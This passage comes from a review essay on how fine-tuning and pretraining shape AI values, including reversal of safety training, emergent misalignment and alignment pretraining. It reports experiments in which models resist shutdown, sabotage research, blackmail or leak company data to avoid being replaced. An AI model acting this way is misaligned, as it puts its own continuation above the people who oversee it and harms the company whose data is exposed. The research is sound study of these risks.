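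In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models that had seen fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models getting close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

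This fits a simple Bayesian learner poorly, because such a learner would treat all examples as evidence regardless of their order. It should therefore resist the same negative examples better after 10,000 positive examples than after 1,000. Bayes' rule can describe where one round of reward training should end even if it doesn't describe what happens over several rounds.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the reversal. They divide the effect of each training step into a push from the new data and a pull that depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their formula, the pull is

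pull = (share of bad answers × their narrowness) − (share of good answers × their narrowness)

A group's narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers within it. It is 1 if the group contains a single answer and 0.1 if it contains ten equally likely ones. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and the bad ones are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the good answers all follow one template, the pull is 0.01 − 0.9, or −0.89. If the good answers are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, the pull is only −0.08. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose its good behaviour much more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

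Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on four sets of safe answers that ranged from a fixed template to varied styles. Models trained on narrower sets became unsafe faster during later training, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A model trained to misbehave also returned to normal quickly after training on harmless data. Reversal therefore affects whatever behaviour the most recent fine-tuning added, whether good or bad, especially if that fine-tuning was narrow.

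The earlier training still affected the models after it was reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their behaviour was back near the original level, and then repeated the first training. Models that had received more of it the first time relearned faster, although their behaviour had looked about the same beforehand, so a developer who tested only their answers would have missed the difference. The experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion weights and supervised fine-tuning on limited data. The researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly, so the formula remains a plausible explanation.

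Later training can weaken a value without opposing it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning for general helpfulness lowered their compassion scores to 1.12 standard deviations below those of the original base model. When the models were fine-tuned on computer code instead, their scores were about the same as the base model's. The paper suggests that data closer in subject to a value displace it more, and that the value may be suppressed rather than erased. The effect may also vary between individual examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that reversion to earlier behavior comes disproportionately from examples that conflict most strongly with the model's current predictions.

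### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training examples to unrelated subjects, may be weaker evidence than it first seems that fine-tuning can easily override a prior. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a few steps of harmless training largely removed the misbehaviour, and a few steps of bad training could then bring it back. The recovery may have been slower than it looked, since answer length explained most of the similar reversal in *An Emergent Mirage*.

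But how broadly the model changes also depends on its prior. As with the right-leaning answers about economics, the examples fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, and the model's earlier associations determine which it adopts. Fine-tuning then overrides the model's preference for good conduct by drawing on what the model has already learned about which kinds of conduct go together. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues similarly attributed emergent misalignment to "persona features", internal patterns associated with particular kinds of character.

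The same mechanism could be useful. If good examples in one area lead a model to adopt the character of a considerate person, it may behave well in areas the examples don't cover. But it could also pick up traits of that character that the developers didn't want. Zhang and colleagues cite emergent misalignment as a reason to try new instructions before changing a model's weights.

### What counts as overriding a prior

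Much of the disagreement about whether fine-tuning is powerful or shallow comes from the use of different measures of success:

| Measure of success | Main evidence | What it suggests about fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model expresses different stances after training | Bhatia and colleagues | Powerful, if the data contain a clear difference in values |
| Survey answers move by a meaningful amount | Zhang and colleagues | Usually sufficient, though often unnecessary |
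| Different models end up alike after the same training | Christian and colleagues; Murthy and colleagues | Partly effective, with some lasting differences |
| The new behaviour survives later training | Ji and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Shallow, especially after narrow training |
| The old behaviour is hard to bring back | Huang and colleagues | Shallow, since earlier training leaves a trace |
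| The model's values are closer to people's | Murthy and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Uncertain, with few direct comparisons |

These results are compatible because a model can change its answers on every question in a test and still return to its old ones after further training. Whether that matters depends on how people will use the model. A company that keeps control of the weights and tests the model after each round of training may need only the change in test answers. If anyone can download and retrain the model, a value that disappears after a few hundred training examples offers little protection.

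Tests of values can also be unreliable. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that the last stretch of pretraining had a stable effect on how readily later training changed a model's refusals. But when the researchers tested for an effect on flattery, the ranking of the models depended on the scoring method, so they did not count the result as evidence of an effect on values in general. Small differences in other studies of values could be equally fragile, especially where the researchers used only one kind of question.

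The strongest argument that fine-tuning can transmit values faithfully is that developers can correct a bias they know about. They can collect judgements on cases where the model and people disagree, choose a penalty weak enough for those judgements to affect the model, and check the result against people's answers. The narrowing gap reported by Christian and colleagues and the synthetic comparisons used by Bhatia and colleagues both support this argument. A learner whose prior is unlike a human's could therefore acquire a particular human value without first acquiring humanlike biases.

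The case is weaker for values that nobody thinks to test. Preference data may contain hardly any examples that bear on them, so under the formula the model stays close to where pretraining put it, and a reward model with the same origins can push it further in the same direction. Larger models might need less data to learn a new value, but the gap in Christian and colleagues' comparisons and the reversion in Ji and colleagues' experiments both grew with model size. Christian and colleagues argue that, for such values, developers have to start with the pretraining data.

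## Making a model's biases more humanlike

Developers can change a model's biases before it sees any judgements about values. They can adjust which things it treats as similar, build in a prior, alter its pretraining text, or teach it the reasons for a rule before showing it examples. Few researchers use human learning as a guide for this. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that about four people work on it full-time. According to the entry, they hope to learn how people acquire traits such as trust and honesty, so that future AI systems can acquire them too.

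### Matching human judgements of similarity

A learner that finds out stealing sweets is wrong has to work out what else is wrong, and the answer depends on which actions it considers similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied learners that predict people's rating of a new action from their ratings of similar ones. In a simple case with two rated actions,

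predicted rating = s_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s_old)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two ratings, s_old is the similarity between the rated actions, and s_new is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Suppose people rate the two actions −60 and −90, where negative means wrong, and the human similarities are 0.5 for s_old and 0.6 for s_new. The formula gives −60 for the new action. A learner that puts s_new at 0.2 predicts −20, which is 40 points too lenient. A learner that gets s_new right but puts s_old at 0.9, an error of the same size, predicts −47, which is 13 points too lenient. A learner therefore most needs to agree with people about how similar new cases are to familiar ones.

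To test this, Wynn and colleagues had people rate the morality of 50 actions from 0 to 100. A simple learning program chose among 25 of these actions for 1,000 rounds, and its reward each round was roughly the human rating of the action it chose. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The program used a language model's measure of how similar the actions were, and the researchers repeated the experiment with about 20 language models.

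When the similarities were closer to people's, the program generally earned higher ratings and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, both during learning and on the new actions. The pattern also appeared for other kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness. The pattern did not hold on new actions when the program had to learn how difficult people found each action, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Values that people disagree about could pose the same problem.

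Models with humanlike similarities might just be better models. Wynn and colleagues therefore blended each model's similarities with human ones, and every model's performance improved. However, the human similarities included the test actions, so blending also gave the program information about the new cases.

The effect was much weaker when chat models made the choices themselves. Across nine models, the correlation between humanlike similarity and average rating was 0.1. Most of them averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. All 50 actions came from a dataset about justice, and the raters were all English speakers in the United States.

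In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) retrained image models to judge similarity as people do. Using data from people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures, they adjusted one model to predict these choices and how uncertain people were. They used that model to label a much larger set of photographs, then trained other models to match the labels. Wynn and colleagues didn't retrain any language model in this way.

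On pictures from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for the retrained models and 62% for a single person. Before retraining, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, and retraining moved them closer to other animals. The retrained models were also less certain about the pictures that people took longer to judge.

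The change also helped with other tasks. When the models classified images after seeing one example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on photographs that tend to fool image models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

A version for values could ask people which of three actions is the odd one out morally. But people may disagree about whether breaking a promise is more like lying or stealing, whereas they largely agree that a lizard is more like a dog than a fern. The vision result shows that developers can give a large network humanlike similarity judgments and that doing so improves generalisation, but not that the same would happen with values.

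### Building in a prior

Human similarity judgements carry all of the raters' biases at once. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) developed a way to give a network one chosen bias. They wrote down a prior over artificial languages that favoured languages with short descriptions, such as "one or more copies of AB". They drew thousands of languages from this prior and used them to train the network to learn new languages quickly. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on a few strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would do better.

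On 56 languages it had not seen, the network learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program with a similar prior. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program.

With plentiful data, the built-in bias made little difference. McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children and measured how well they predicted new sentences. The network with the built-in bias scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, where lower is better. The gap was largest for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, which scored 51.2 with the bias and 57.4 without it. A moral prior might likewise matter most for values that people rarely express.

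*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method gives the network only a good starting point, not a prior. A true prior keeps influencing a learner throughout training, but McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

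They also object that the test used only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network scored perfectly on the common strings, but it correctly predicted where a string would end only for strings with up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned a rule that works for any number of As. A network with a built-in moral prior could similarly pass tests on ordinary cases and fail on unusual ones.

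The network may also acquire something other than the intended bias. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that preparing a network on a single language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, if that language required a useful skill such as counting. They add that the mathematical result behind the method guarantees only that the network learns some prior, which may not be the one its designers specified.

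All these experiments concern language, but *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the method to learning concepts. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) describes a related method that Qiu and colleagues used on a problem closer to learning values. The researchers trained language models on examples from a Bayesian assistant, and the models became better at updating their beliefs in recommendation and shopping tasks.

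To build in a moral prior, researchers would have to write down how probable each possible moral rule is. Some parts might be manageable, such as the expectation that a new rule concerns what people do rather than what they fail to prevent. Ayars and Nichols attribute that expectation to experience with earlier rules. A prior for how people rank loyalty against fairness would be much harder to write. McCoy and Griffiths also found that their method worked less well with transformers, which today's language models use.

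### Changing the pretraining text

Developers can also change a model's learned prior by changing its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

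The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Scenarios with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
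| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues note that in many of the added documents an AI system considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered text contained hardly any such situations. The difference remained after identical fine-tuning. When the researchers told the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

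Examples of bad behaviour in training data may even be useful. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, filtering out every description of cruelty or deceit could make a model harder to correct.

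Developers can use this method without restarting pretraining. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful choices was 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% with the documents added throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

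These results come from only one training run per model, and choosing between two described actions is easier than behaving well during a long task. In OpenAI's similar experiment, the benefit appeared on multiple-choice questions but not in tests where models carried out tasks. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The documents describe how AI systems behave, so a model could learn from them that AI systems accept being shut down without learning how people weigh fairness against loyalty. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that expectations about AI characters affect a model's behavior. In one test, Claude sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems act, much of it probably from science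 fiction.

They therefore trained a Claude base model on documents about Anthropic's written principles and on stories about AI systems that follow them. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test. In their experiments, improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning. These tests required the model to act, so they are better evidence of how it behaves than multiple-choice questions, but they cover only one company's models.

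Researchers have also tried to teach a single value this way. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on documents about compassion for animals with training on questions and answers about the same subject. The document training included about 5.1 million words and word pieces relevant to compassion, while the question-and-answer training included about 0.2 million. Any advantage for the documents could therefore come from their quantity.

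*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that documents about good behaviour don't give a model practice in behaving well, and studies what happens when developers introduce the assistant's character and values during pretraining. Other researchers have used human preferences in pretraining itself (Korbak and colleagues, 2023, and Maini and colleagues, 2025, both cited by Tice and colleagues). But people can't rate hundreds of billions of words by hand, so developers need a program to apply human preferences at that scale. Reward models inherit biases from the models they are built on, and such a program could bring similar biases into the base model.

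### Teaching the reasons for rules

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI said it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Anthropic-supported experiments have already measured the effect of such teaching. Li and colleagues, whose models learned different values from the same conversations about cheese, also applied their method to a safety problem. They wrote documents explaining why an AI system shouldn't put its own survival first, including how fear of being shut down can distort its judgement. They trained two models on the documents, then fine-tuned both on simple conversations.

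In the test, each model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

Li and colleagues tested whether explanations help only because they give the model more information. They compared three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and both led to less harmful behaviour than the rules alone, so some of the benefit of the reasons probably came from the extra detail.

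Reasons were better than subrules at preventing models from misinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful action. One model did this in 20% of cases after learning the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The other model did so in 6%, 2% and 0% of cases. A subrule settles one more case, whereas a reason also counts against any interpretation that would defeat the rule's purpose.

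The documents let Li and colleagues reach the same results with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples, but they may be unnecessary when there are enough examples. When trained on up to 80,000 examples with written-out reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents. Its harmful behaviour was close to zero with or without them, so a harder test might still show a difference.

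Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model can also learn to recite a principle without following it. Developers usually have language models write the documents, so the reasons in them may come partly from the writer model and not only from the people whose values they are supposed to explain.

### What the methods require

| Method | What developers need | Evidence on values | Evidence from other areas |
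|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human similarity judgements | Human comparisons of many cases, and a way to retrain the model's representations | Wynn and colleagues: faster and safer learning by a simple program, but a weak correlation for chat models | Muttenthaler and colleagues: better generalisation in vision |
| Building in a prior | An explicit probability for every rule the learner might consider | The experiments described above don't test moral rules | McCoy and Griffiths: about ten times fewer examples for artificial languages |
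| Changing pretraining text | Access to the base model, and about 500 million words and word pieces of documents for the late version | Tice and colleagues: harmful choices down from 45% to 9% | Small losses in general ability |
| Teaching reasons | Written principles with explanations, about 41 million words and word pieces of documents, and examples of good conduct | Li and colleagues: harmful behaviour down from 68% to 5% | Not needed, since the tests concern conduct directly |

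In the two methods with the best evidence on values, developers tell a model which values to adopt and why, or how AI systems with those values behave. The success of these methods shows that developers can move a learned prior towards values they have chosen without first making the model learn as people do. Methods that imitate human learning could matter more for values that nobody has thought to write down, but researchers have tested them mostly on pictures and grammar.

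### Whether human biases are worth copying

Human biases include prejudices, such as the stereotype about faces in Uddenberg and colleagues' chains. In the 2024 preprint of the vision study, Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable. They add that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures, so developers also have to choose whose biases to copy.

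A learner more flexible than a humanlike one could transmit some values more faithfully. Suppose a community holds a value that goes against most people's inclinations. A humanlike learner starts at 99 to 1 against it, while a flexible learner starts at even odds. As in the earlier examples, each case that fits the value raises its odds ninefold. After one case, the flexible learner favours the value by 9 to 1, but the humanlike learner is still at 11 to 1 against. With plenty of good data, both would learn the value, much as McCoy and Griffiths's two networks ended up predicting English almost equally well.

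But when there are no informative cases, the flexible learner stays at even odds and has to guess. If the value suits people's inclinations, the humanlike learner will probably guess correctly. Large amounts of data don't remove this problem, because some situations will still be unlike anything in the data. Humanlike biases are therefore most useful in those situations, and flexibility is most useful where people have given evidence of their values.

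One reply to the case against copying human biases is that a machine needs only the ones that govern generalisation. It could share people's sense of which cases are alike and learn from data how people judge those cases. Wynn and colleagues' formula gives this some support, since it keeps similarities separate from ratings. If McCoy and Griffiths's method can be made to work reliably, developers could use it to build in a useful bias and leave out a harmful one.

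However, a prejudice can itself be a way of generalising. If raters consider shouting by a member of one ethnic group more like violence than the same shouting by a member of another, a learner that copies their similarity judgements will judge the two people differently, even if all the ratings it learned from were fair. Developers can look for this by changing only the person's group in a description and checking whether the similarity judgements change. But some differences between people matter morally. Most people think it is worse for a judge to accept a gift from a defendant than for a neighbour to do so, and a learner should preserve that distinction. Developers can't identify which distinctions are prejudices from similarity judgements alone, so they also need people's considered views on that question.
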